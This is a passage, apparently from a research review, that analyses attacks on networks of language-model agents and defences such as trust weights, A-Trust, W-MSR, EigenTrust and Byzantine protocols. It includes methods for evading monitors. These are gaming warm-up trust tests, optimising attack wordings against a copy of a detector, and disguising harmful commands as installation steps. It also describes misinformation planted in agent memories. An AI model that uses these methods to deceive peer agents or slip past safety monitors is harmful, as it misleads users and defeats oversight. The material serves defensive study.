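The paper uses "attack success rate" (ASR) for the attacker's share in its theory and for a different quantity in its experiments. The measured ASR is the fraction of all honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one after ten rounds. It covers only questions that every honest agent gets right at the end when no attacker is present. With six agents, the ASR was 65% for a hub attacker, 33% in the complete graph and 24% for a leaf attacker, averaged over six models, both sets of questions and four combinations of personality prompts.

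These rates are in the order the model predicts. Their closeness to the shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23 calculated above is a coincidence, because the peer pull of 0.5 was only an example. A share measures how far beliefs move, while the ASR measures how many answers flip. If the leaves of a star are certain of the right answer and the hub is malicious, each leaf's final probability for the attacker's answer equals its peer pull. Raising the pull from 0.49 to 0.51 then barely changes the attacker's share, but it switches every leaf to the attacker's answer and raises the ASR from 0% to 100%.

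The averages also don't show the large differences between models. On common-sense questions with highly agreeable, unassertive honest agents, a GPT-OSS-120B attacker succeeded 99% of the time at the hub but only 5% in the complete graph. With the same prompts, Ministral-3-14B's rates were 91% and 70%.

### Resistance to peers and useful agreement

Making honest agents harder to persuade is the simplest defence in the model, since it doesn't require suspecting any particular agent. A developer can do this by telling agents to look for a specific flaw in their own reasoning before they accept a peer's claim. Making honest agents moderately rather than highly agreeable reduced the average ASR across the paper's detailed results from 80% to 51% for a hub attacker, from 38% to 27% in the complete graph and from 31% to 17% for a leaf attacker.

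Extra stubbornness also makes honest agents learn less from one another. Suppose A1 is the only one of six agents to have read a relevant document, and it is right while the other five are wrong. If A1 holds firmly to its answer, its share of the group's opinion follows the same formulas as an attacker's. Making the other five more stubborn therefore reduces A1's influence exactly as much as it would reduce an attacker's. Stubbornness also preserves disagreements between honest agents. In the complete graph, the gap between two honest agents' opinions shrinks only to 1 − ψ of its original size in the long run.

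The next table shows both effects for the complete graph of six agents.

| Peer pull | Trust weight on the attacker | Honest agents' disagreement that remains | Attacker's share of honest agents' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.05 |

The defences in the last two rows give the same protection. Raising everyone's stubbornness leaves 80% of the honest agents' disagreement in place, while lowering trust in the attacker alone leaves 50%. This difference is the main argument for trust weights, but it depends on the defender knowing whose weight to lower.

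Stubbornness, meaning attachment to prior beliefs, can be useful even without an attacker. The method in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a numerical belief for each agent and updates it as the agents talk. All four of the tested models distorted beliefs when passing them on as text. Llama-4-Scout, for example, shifted them uniformly downwards. Groups without stubbornness compounded uneven distortions until they agreed confidently on a wrong value, while stubborn groups stayed close to the right one.

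Agreeableness can also protect a group, which the Friedkin-Johnsen model doesn't predict. In Abedini and colleagues' complete graphs, highly agreeable GPT-5 mini agents had an average ASR of 2.5%, compared with 15.5% for moderately agreeable ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.5% and 14%. This is probably because agreeable agents follow the majority, and each of them hears from four honest agents and one attacker. In the star with a malicious hub, where each leaf hears only from the hub, highly agreeable agents did much worse than moderately agreeable ones.

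### Trust from questions with known answers

Abedini and colleagues' own defence sets trust weights by testing the agents. The system's owner mixes in questions whose answers it knows and scores each agent on its first answer, before the agent has read any messages. This avoids punishing an honest agent for an error it picked up from an attacker. Each agent gets a weight between 0 and 1 that is the same for all its readers.

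The owner then attaches the weight to each of the agent's messages as a label. The agents that receive the messages have prompts instructing them to rank their peers by trust and follow the most trusted ones rather than the majority. No program multiplies beliefs by weights, so the defence works only to the extent that the models follow these instructions.

In the warm-up version, agents answer ten test questions in advance. Each agent's weight is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a weight of 0.64, and the weights then stay fixed. In the sparse version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random fifth of the real questions:

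e′ = 0.8e + 0.2(c − W), W′ = W + 0.4e′.

W is the agent's current weight, and c is 1 if its opening answer was right and 0 if wrong. The running error e starts at 0, and primes mark the new values. The owner keeps W between 0 and 1. An agent that is always wrong falls from 0.5 to 0.46 after one update and reaches 0 after seven. Only one question in five triggers an update, so reaching 0 takes about 35 questions.

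In the test, the attacker was highly stubborn and persuasive, and the honest agents were set to medium on both traits. The table gives the ASR, averaged over the three attacker positions and both sets of questions.

| Model | No defence | Sparse updates | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% |
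| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% |

Warm-up weights lowered the attack success rate for all five models. Sparse updates lowered it for four but raised it for MiniMax-M2.5, although the paper's text describes a consistent decrease. The table leaves out Gemini 3 Flash, one of the most vulnerable models in the earlier tests. Ministral-3-14B's rate without the defence is uncertain, since the paper's breakdown by position averages 67% under apparently the same settings.

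The attacker in these tests was easy to identify because its prompt gave it a wrong answer to every question. It should therefore have failed all ten warm-up questions and received a weight of 0. An attacker that recognises the warm-up questions can answer them correctly, and frozen weights then make the attack more effective.

The paper reports the defended results only as averages over attacker positions, but these averages limit how high the hub attacker's success rate could have been. With Qwen3-235B and no defence, the hub attacker succeeded 52% of the time and attackers in the other two positions 7% each. With warm-up weights, the average over all three was 3%. If each position counts equally, the hub attacker succeeded at most about 10% of the time. For GPT-5 mini, the same calculation shows that the hub attacker's success rate fell from 39% to at most 8%.

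The defence therefore seems to work at the hub, even though trust weights make no difference there under the Friedkin-Johnsen formula. This is probably because the labels are absolute, while the model's weights are relative. A leaf that sees a trust label of 0 on its only source can ignore the message and keep its own answer, whereas in the model it would have to give that source all its trust.

### What the defence costs and requires

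In their abstract for a July 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Abedini and colleagues claim that the defence works "without sacrificing cooperative performance". But the full version from March gives no accuracy figures for a network with the defence and no attacker. The ASR cannot substitute for these figures because it excludes the harder questions, where honest agents disagree and trust labels could do the most damage.

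There are two reasons to expect some loss. First, following the most trusted agent gives up the benefit of a vote. If five honest agents are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the top-ranked agent alone. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss would be smaller. Second, ten questions are too few to rank honest agents reliably. An agent with a true accuracy of 80% has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, which gives it a weight of at most 0.36, and an 11% chance of getting all ten right, which gives it a weight of 1.

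The defence also needs a central manager that knows the answers, keeps the weights and labels the messages. This fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which is about open networks of independent agents with no central authority. The researchers acknowledge that their defence changes the threat model slightly. A company that runs all of its own agents could provide a central manager without much difficulty. If the agents belong to different owners, those owners would have to agree on who tests them, and anyone who corrupted the manager could make every honest agent follow an attacker.

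The test questions must also resemble the real work. An agent has one weight for all subjects, so a good record on common-sense questions also gives its advice on choosing software more influence. Abedini and colleagues note that an attacker might want to influence only certain decisions, which the test questions may not cover. In the installation example, the owner would need a set of web pages with known correct summaries. The browsing agent is honest, so it could summarise them all correctly, earn a high weight and then copy a harmful command from the next page it reads. Its weight would not reflect this new infection, because it is based on past accuracy.

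### Scoring single messages by attention

Scoring each message could catch such an infection without waiting for the agent's record to change. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces A-Trust, which computes a score from a language model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to what the model computes next. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights. The researchers found that heads tend to give untrustworthy messages more weight than ordinary ones, and that different heads respond to different faults.

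A-Trust passes each message, along with the task and the earlier conversation, through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For every head, it records the attention a₁, …, aₘ that the last token gives to the message's m tokens and takes their geometric mean:

(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₘ)^(1/m).

The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. A-Trust averages the heads with the same index across all layers, which reduces each message to 32 values. Heads that share an index have no particular connection, so averaging them probably discards useful information.

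Six logistic regressions then estimate the probability that the message has each of six faults: false facts, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor language. The researchers trained them on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had exactly one fault. The system withholds a message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold. In effect, the message's trust weight becomes 0, but the sender's other messages still get through.

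The main tests used groups of four to six agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages. Asking GPT-4o to rate each message caught 50% to 68%, and measuring how improbable the text was under a language model caught 43% to 65%. The results below are for physics questions in a complete graph of four agents. The attacks include the two from Huang and colleagues' study of faulty agents.

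| Attack | Measure | No defence | A-Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong answers | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| Rewritten role | Wrong answers | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| Errors inserted into messages | Wrong answers | 74.5% | 49.1% |
| False claims, as in NetSafe | Wrong answers | 63.9% | 46.8% |
| Intercepted messages | Refusals to do the task | 94.6% | 23.5% |

For attacks measured by wrong answers, most of the error rate that remains with the defence comes from the agents' ordinary mistakes. Inserted errors added 35 percentage points to the error rate without the defence and 6.5 with it. He and colleagues say that A-Trust reduces accuracy by less than 2% when there is no attack, but in their results the loss exceeded two points in six of the twelve combinations of task and topology and reached 4.1 points on programming tasks in the complete graph.

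A-Trust also flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. This figure covers only questions that the group answered correctly. The true rate of false alarms may be higher, because honest agents made the most mistakes on the questions left out.

A-Trust doesn't need an honest majority because, unlike BlindGuard, it doesn't compare agents with one another. When three of the four agents were malicious, it caught 75% to 84% of their messages. It is weakest at judging factual accuracy, which matters most against an agent that argues fluently for a wrong answer. At the threshold that caught 91% of false statements, it also flagged 33% of acceptable messages. The system therefore has Gemini 2.0 Flash check uncertain claims with Google Search, and the results above include this help. None of the six faults covers harmful instructions as such, so a harmful command could pass if it is presented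 as a clear, relevant and well-written installation step.

The system also removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions were flagged. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but the malicious agents attacked persistently. At the detection rates above, an agent that attacked on every second question would have about half of its messages flagged and would stay in the network. He and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the defence but did not test the system against them.

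A-Trust needs access to a model's attention weights, which companies generally don't provide when they offer a model only as an online service. A separate open model can act as the monitor instead, and the check takes about 0.4 seconds per message. As the monitor, Llama 3.1 8B still caught 79% to 89% of malicious messages when the agents ran on GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024. It may do worse when agents run on today's much more capable models, whose errors could be too subtle to affect such a small monitor's attention.

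## What can be guaranteed when some agents lie

Any trust score can be wrong about an agent. Distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network, avoids this problem by assuming that some participants lie and nobody knows which ones. Its theorems establish how many liars a network can withstand, whatever the liars say, as long as the honest participants follow the protocol.

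### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. The commander and any of the lieutenants may be traitors who tell different people different things. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. Computer scientists now call a participant "Byzantine" if it may misbehave in any way.

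In a group of three agents, one liar can prevent the two honest agents from agreeing. Suppose A1 tells A2 to install a program, and A3 reports that A1 told it not to. Either A3 is lying or A1 gave two different orders, and A2 cannot tell which. A2 must therefore obey A1, in case A1 is honest. By the same reasoning, A3 must obey the order it received. If A1 is the liar, A2 and A3 do opposite things even though both are honest.

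Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three receivers tells the other two what A1 sent it, then follows the majority of the three versions. If the liar is a receiver, each honest receiver still has two correct versions. If the liar is A1, all three receivers are honest, so they see the same three versions and make the same choice.

Withstanding f liars requires at least 3f + 1 agents. If fewer were enough, three generals could each simulate a third of the agents and so solve the three-general case, which is impossible. Six agents can therefore withstand only one liar, and withstanding two requires at least seven. With six agents, the protocol also needs 25 messages instead of 5 to spread one agent's value, although ordinary software can do the forwarding without a language model.

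The agents also need enough separate routes between them. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it, or one less than the number of agents if the graph is complete. To withstand f liars, a network needs a connectivity of at least 2f + 1. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives short proofs of both limits. If A1 can reach A6 only through two agents and one of them lies, A6 may receive two conflicting versions and be unable to tell which is right. With a third separate route, two of the three versions agree. The star and the two-way chain have a connectivity of 1, so neither can withstand even one liar.

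Unforgeable signatures remove most of these limits. A liar can no longer alter an order while passing it on, and a commander that signs two conflicting orders leaves proof that it lied. Lamport and colleagues show that honest participants can then agree despite any number of liars, as long as the honest ones can reach each other without going through a liar. This condition fails when all messages pass through a malicious hub, because the hub can still withhold them. A shared message history also prevents a liar from telling different agents different things, but it lets a malicious message infect more agents.

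Agents can all agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that if an input device supplies a meaningless value, their protocol ensures only that every processor uses the same one. In the installation example, the browsing agent is honest and could sign an accurate summary of the attacker's page, and all the other agents would then agree on the harmful command.

### Trimming extreme values

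The generals' protocol requires agents to know the routes through the network. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) that works without this knowledge. The designer sets F, the largest number of lying neighbours they expect any honest agent to have. Each agent holds a number, such as a sensor reading or a probability, and reads its neighbours' numbers in every round. It discards the F highest numbers above its own and the F lowest numbers below its own. If there are fewer than F numbers on either side, it discards all the numbers on that side. It then averages the rest with its own.

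Suppose A1 holds 0.3 in the complete graph of six agents. The honest agents send it 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and a malicious A6 sends 1. With F = 1, A1 discards 0.1 and 1 and moves to 0.35, whereas a plain average would be 0.42. If A6 sends 0.45 instead, A1 keeps that number, but it lies within the honest agents' range. A liar's number that A1 keeps always lies within this range, because A1 must have discarded F others at least as extreme, and at least one of those came from an honest agent. A stubborn attacker therefore cannot pull honest agents outside the range of their opening values, whereas in the Friedkin-Johnsen model it captures every agent that has no attachment to its prior.

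That protection holds on any graph, but honest agents reach agreement only if the graph is dense enough, and high connectivity doesn't guarantee agreement. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes this kind of stalemate. For example, six agents can form two triangles, with each agent also linked to one agent in the other triangle. If the agents in one triangle start with 0 and those in the other start with 1, each agent has only one neighbour that disagrees with it, and with F = 1 it discards that neighbour's number in every round. The two triangles never agree, even though no agent lies and the connectivity is 3.

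W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F lying neighbours. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that reads at least r agents outside its own group. An agent that reads 2F + 1 outsiders, all with higher numbers than its own, discards F of them. At most F of the remaining F + 1 are liars, so at least one honest outsider still influences it. A 2F-robust graph is not enough in general, because W-MSR fails on some of them, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022).

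The table applies both theories to networks of six agents.

| Topology | Connectivity | Liars withstood by the generals' approach, unsigned | Robustness | Meets the W-MSR condition for one liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way chain | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Star | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Two linked triangles | 3 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Wheel | 3 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Complete graph | 5 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

The robustness of a graph of n agents is at most n/2, rounded up, and the complete graph reaches this maximum, as *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) notes. A network therefore needs at least nine agents to meet the condition for two liars. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so a smaller network might also tolerate two liars.

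In the star, each leaf reads only the hub. With F = 1, a leaf discards the hub's number whenever it differs from its own, so the leaf's number never changes. A malicious hub then does no harm, but an honest hub can't help the leaves agree. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), which applies W-MSR to groups of robots, warns that agents with too few neighbours may fail to agree even when none of them is lying. With F = 0, a leaf accepts whatever the hub sends, even if the hub is malicious.

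Trimming also discards the input of an honest agent that knows more than the others. Suppose A1 has read the relevant document and gives the right answer a probability of 1, while the other five agents in the complete graph give it 0. With F = 1, all five discard A1's number. A1 discards one of their zeros and averages the other four with its own number, so its belief falls to 0.2 after one round and 0.04 after two. The group converges on the wrong answer without breaking the guarantee, because 0 is within the range of the honest agents' initial beliefs.

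### EigenTrust

W-MSR keeps no record of which agents have been reliable. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes such a record for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers (members' computers) offered fake files. Each peer rates another by taking the number of good downloads it has had from that peer, subtracting the number of bad ones, and replacing negative results with 0. It then divides its ratings by their total so that they add up to 1, which stops a liar from gaining influence by giving enormous ratings.

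To combine the ratings, EigenTrust gives more weight to the opinions of trusted peers:

tⱼ ← (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + apⱼ.

Here tⱼ is peer j's global trust score and cᵢⱼ is peer i's rating of peer j. The numbers pⱼ divide a fixed amount of trust among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and the parameter a sets how much these numbers count. EigenTrust repeats the calculation until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten repetitions in a simulation with 1,000 peers.

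The method needs pre-trusted peers to resist collusion. Suppose A5 and A6 give all their trust to each other. A1 to A4 split theirs equally among themselves, except that A4 gives a quarter of its trust to A5. With a = 0, trust flows into the colluding pair in every repetition and never comes back, so the pair ends up with all of it. If A1 is pre-trusted and a = 0.2, the pair's combined share is only 17%, about half of what two average agents would have. The method then depends on A1, and Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious group.

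In the EigenTrust simulations with 40% malicious peers, about 87% of downloads were fake without the algorithm and about 10% with it, even when the malicious peers praised each other. Honest peers' mistakes caused much of these remaining fakes. Attackers did better when they earned some real trust: when malicious peers supplied genuine files half of the time, 28% of all downloads were fake.

Attackers did even better when some malicious peers supplied only genuine files and gave all their trust to others that supplied only fakes. For 500 genuine uploads, they achieved about 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when every malicious peer supplied both kinds of file. EigenTrust also offers no protection against a peer that sends one virus in every hundred files, which is a serious gap for agents that run commands.

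### Fake identities

All limits on the number of liars assume that an attacker can't create more. In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins a network under many identities. Seven fake agents outvote six honest ones and exceed every limit given above. EigenTrust is vulnerable because it reserves 10% of downloads for peers with a trust score of 0, so that newcomers can prove themselves. An attacker can fill this pool with new identities and replace each one after it has sent a fake file.

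Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each identity harder to obtain, for example by requiring newcomers to solve a puzzle that computers cannot. This doesn't suit agent networks, because their honest members are also programs. A fee or proof of a human owner would be more practical.

Another approach limits the total trust that fake identities can receive, however many there are. In the EigenTrust example, the colluding pair's 17% depends only on how much trust A4 gives to A5. If a thousand more fake agents joined the pair and kept all their trust within the group, the whole group would share the same 17%.

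SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), two protocols that Haifeng Yu and co-workers designed for social networks, use a similar bottleneck. An attacker can link its fake identities to each other freely but must win a real person's trust for each link to the honest region. Random walks that start in the honest region therefore rarely cross into the fake one. The protocols accept an identity only if its walks meet those of the participant that checks it. With n honest participants, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √n · log n fake identities per link between the regions, and SybilLimit on the order of log n. Both bounds assume that the honest region is well connected and that not too many links join it to the fake one.

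These protocols would help little in a framework that automatically connects every new agent to all the others, because the attacker then gets its links without effort. A company that runs all its own agents can instead control who may add one. The bounds matter most for open networks in which agents have different owners and choose whom to deal with.

### What carries over to language agents

W-MSR needs values it can rank from lowest to highest, so it can't be applied to written advice. Agents could exchange only probabilities and have ordinary software discard the extreme values. This would leave no text to carry an injected instruction, but the agents could no longer give each other reasons or pass on documents.

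The theorems also assume that the number of liars stays within a limit. In an agent network, honest agents that read a malicious message may start to repeat it. The complete graph of six agents withstands only one liar, so if A6 is malicious, the guarantee no longer holds once A6 infects a single honest agent. Below the epidemic threshold, an infection eventually dies out, but the number of liars may exceed the limit before then.

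Agents that run on the same model also tend to fail together. Suppose an attack fools each of five honest agents 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, it fools three or more of them 0.9% of the time. If they all fail on the same attacks, it fools all five 10% of the time. Lamport and colleagues base majority voting on the assumption that all processors without a fault produce the same output, but honest language agents may all produce the same mistake.

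However, language agents can check a message's content, an ability the theory leaves out. An agent that can solve an arithmetic problem doesn't need to count votes to reject a wrong answer. This helps to explain why, in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of language agents working on school mathematics kept their consensus in most topologies with up to six malicious agents out of seven, far beyond the limit of one third. The result is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst possible liars and agents with no independent way to check a claim.

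### Byzantine-tolerant methods in tests

Several designs borrow the voting protocols directly. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes two earlier designs. In BlockAgents, a leader proposes an answer and a majority of the other evaluating agents must approve it. Trusted MultiLLMN weights each vote by the voter's reputation, which makes it vulnerable to an attacker that behaves well at first. Jo and Park's own system, DecentLLMs, has no leader, because several malicious leaders in a row can cause long delays.

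Groups of agents may fail to reach a decision more often than they reach a wrong one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of language agents, some of them Byzantine, had to settle on a value that an honest agent had proposed. Most failures occurred because the group reached no decision, rather than because it chose an invalid value. An ASR that counts only wrong answers would miss an attacker that prevents a decision.

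*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts W-MSR to text in a method called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). Each agent uses its own model to rate its own answer and every answer it receives on a scale from 0 to 1. It discards the lowest-rated answers, up to F of them and only those rated below its own, then rewrites its answer using the remaining ones. Because SAC discards only low-rated answers, the paper requires a graph that is (F + 1)-robust instead of (2F + 1)-robust. A run with seven agents and six rounds takes 91 model calls.

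SAC's guarantee is weaker than W-MSR's. Every answer that an agent keeps is rated at least as high as the worst-rated answer from a reliable agent, but the ratings may be wrong. It also does not follow that reliable agents stay connected to each other after the filtering, although Lee and colleagues conclude that they do. In a complete graph of seven agents with F = 3, a reliable agent may read three reliable agents and three liars. If it rates the liars' answers above its own and the other three below, it discards every answer from the other reliable agents and keeps the liars' answers.

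In the main tests, four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker worked on each question. The attacker sent a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence in them. The last test had four strong agents and three attackers. The rival method, CP-WBFT from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, weights answers by the sender's stated confidence. The table gives accuracy before and after six rounds in the complete graph.

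| Questions and models (strong, weak) | Strong agents, CP-WBFT | Strong agents, SAC | Weak agents, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% |
| 30 common-sense questions (GPT-5, GPT-4o) | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% |
| MATH-500 (Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B) | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% |
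| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6 Sol, none) | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% | – |

CP-WBFT collapsed because it relied on the attacker's stated confidence. SAC ignores stated confidence, so this attack was a favourable test for it. SAC protected strong agents far better than CP-WBFT did and made weak agents more accurate.

In four of the five tests, however, strong agents were less accurate after six rounds of SAC than before they read any messages. On HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, four of the seven agents answered every problem correctly before communicating. A plain vote on the opening answers would therefore have solved every problem, but the vote after SAC solved 93%. Lee and colleagues do not report a vote on the opening answers for the other tests, so their results don't show whether SAC improved on such a vote there.

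Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attacker, which did not adapt its answers to SAC's ratings. A persuasive attacker could do much better. In Abedini and colleagues' star network, a malicious leaf persuaded the hub in one round. A model that finds an argument that convincing will probably also rate the answer above its own, and SAC never discards an answer rated above the model's own.

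## Independent tests and attackers who adapt

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the defences, who also chose the attacks and the tasks. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a rare independent test in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*. They rebuilt four of other researchers' defences in a film recommender, which differs greatly from the small question-answering groups in most earlier tests.

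### A network of users and films

The recommender, AgentCF, gives every user and every film its own language agent. A user agent keeps notes on its user's tastes, and a film agent keeps a description of its film. In each turn, a user agent judges one to three films, and then the agents involved rewrite their notes or descriptions. Adversarial content in a film's description can therefore enter a user's notes and pass from there to other films' descriptions.

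Hu and colleagues varied the connectivity by changing how many films each user judges per turn and by spreading 100 users over 200, 100 or 50 films. When each user judges two films per turn, each film is judged by an average of one user per turn if there are 200 films and four if there are 50.

In the main experiments, the attacker controlled a quarter of the users and a quarter of the films. In a misinformation attack adapted from NetSafe, the malicious agents promoted obscure concepts, such as "Letterist cinema", that were unlikely to turn up by chance. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of the other agents whose memory contained the planted content, measured after every turn and separately for users and films. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether their memories contained the content. The researchers spot-checked these judgements by text matching but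 did not calibrate them against human labels.

### How the four defences did

Each defence needed changes before it could run in the recommender.

| Defence | Attack | Changes to the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Misinformation | New graph of users and films, with edges that carry the agents' memories; new training on labelled attacks | Fewer contaminated users in every setting; almost no benefit for films in the sparsest settings |
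| BlindGuard | Misinformation | New encoder, because some films meet far more users than others | Moderately fewer contaminated users in most settings; little benefit for films except in the smallest catalogue |
| T-Guard | Content planted in well-connected films | The original design's comparison of images with text left out, since the recommender has no images | Slower spread and a lower final level however many films users judged per turn |
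| M-Guard | Selfish personalities planted in user agents | Instructions rewritten for films; new ranking of important agents | Less contamination, with a larger early effect in smaller catalogues |

T-Guard traces how suspicion would spread along the edges and sorts agents into three levels: those that carry on as usual, those that can no longer trigger certain memory updates, and those that lose all memory updates. T-Guard helped about equally at one and two films per turn and much more at three. M-Guard is only partly a graph defence. It warns agents that reveal their instructions, adds safety instructions before the system starts, and monitors agents more often if their role or position is important.

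The results suggest that all four ideas work outside the settings they were designed for. However, both detectors protected users better than films, a weakness that tests with interchangeable agents could not have revealed. Hu and colleagues suggest that BlindGuard struggles because every user meets a fixed number of films, while the number of users a film meets varies widely, so the detector has no stable standard for a normal film. G-Safeguard did somewhat better than BlindGuard against the same attack, but it had been trained on labelled examples of that attack.

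The researchers did not measure the quality of the recommendations while a defence was running, so a defence that isolated many legitimate films could still have looked good. They also used a single data set and did not test whether the differences would hold up over repeated runs.

### More contact without more spread

More connectivity usually helped the attacks, but not always. In the misinformation attack, user contamination did not rise steadily with the number of films per turn. Film contamination grew fastest at three films per turn and slowest at two, although its final level rose with connectivity. An attack that extracts the system's private instructions eventually recovered more of them at two films per turn than at one or three.

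A likely reason is correction by honest contacts, as in NetSafe. Hu and colleagues put this into a formula for the odds that a user is contaminated in the long run:

odds = [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ] / [(1 − a)kg + r].

Here k is the number of films per turn and a is the malicious share of films. The top line is the chance of meeting at least one malicious film in a turn. Below it, g is the strength of recovery through each honest contact, and r is recovery that happens regardless of contact. With a quarter of the films malicious, the formula gives these contaminated shares:

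| Films per turn | Honest contact has no effect (g = 0, r = 1) | Both kinds of recovery (g = 1, r = 0.5) | Only honest contact helps (g = 1, r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 2 | 30% | 17.9% | 23% |
| 3 | 37% | 17.4% | 20% |

The same change in the graph can therefore make an attack worse, milder, or first one and then the other. The formula ignores contamination that honest agents pass on, and the researchers call it an over-simplification because it predicted some attacks much better than others. Still, it explains why the choice of language model matters so much. In the researchers' tests, newer models were harder to contaminate, perhaps because they correct false claims more often.

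### What a fair adaptive test requires

Hu and colleagues ran the same attacks in the recommender with each defence switched on and off. The attackers did nothing to evade the defences, and the researchers leave adaptive attackers to future work. Their study is a reproduction, which can show that a defence works in a new setting but not that it still works against an attacker who has studied it. Results against fixed attacks are not enough, because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that many defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) failed once attackers adapted to them.

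In a fair adaptive test, the attacker knows the scoring rule, can submit messages and see their scores, and has time to optimise the attack against those scores. Queries matter even when the detector is good. Suppose each wording of an attack has an independent 5% chance of passing the detector. An attacker who can try wordings in private then has a 90% chance of finding one that passes within 45 attempts. In a live network, each failed attempt could get the attacker's agent isolated, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can test wordings without that risk. The code for *SAIGuard*, for instance, is public.

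The test must also be fair to the defender. An attack message that passes because it has become harmless is not a success, so the attack has to keep its original aim. The defender may respond with a stricter threshold, but the results should then include the false isolations it causes.

A brief literature search found no attack optimised directly against G-Safeguard or its successors, but it could easily have missed one. The closest examples are a small test of BlindGuard by its own developers and an experiment on trust weights by Abedini and colleagues.

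### An attacker who passes the trust test

The warm-up version of the trust defence by Abedini and colleagues uses ten test questions to fix each agent's trust weight in advance. In their experiment, the adaptive attacker knew when these questions came, answered them correctly, and then went back to arguing for wrong answers. The researchers call this the worst case because an agent in a real network would not be told which questions are the test.

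They also tried a combined version that starts with the warm-up weights and then applies the sparse updates. The table gives the ASR, averaged over the three attacker positions (hub, leaf and complete graph) and both sets of questions.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Warm-up plus updates, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 61% | 8% |
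| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 46% | 17% |

With frozen weights, the defence raised the average ASR over the five models from 22% to 73%, because the system directed honest agents to follow their most trusted peers and then gave the attacker a high trust label. For GPT-OSS-120B, ASR rose from below 30% to above 80% in all three positions. Even in the complete graph, the trust labels overrode the honest majority.

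Updating the weights repaired most of this damage, but it brought the ASR below the no-defence level only for Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3-235B. Against the other three models, the attacker still did better than it would have without trust weights. The average ASR over all five was 22%, the same as with no defence. It is more accurate to say that the updates mostly cancelled the harm done by the warm-up than to conclude, as Abedini and colleagues do, that their trust mechanism holds up under adaptive attack.

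The update rule suggests why. An attacker with a perfect warm-up score starts with a weight of 1. If all its later opening answers are wrong, its weight falls to 0.61 after three updates and to 0 after seven. An honest agent with 80% accuracy in the warm-up starts at 0.64, so the attacker outranks it until the third update. With one update every five questions on average, the attacker leads for about 15 questions and keeps some trust for about 35. The 35% for GPT-5 mini may therefore combine a very high success rate early on with a much lower one later. The later recovery doesn't help a user who makes an important decision in the early period.

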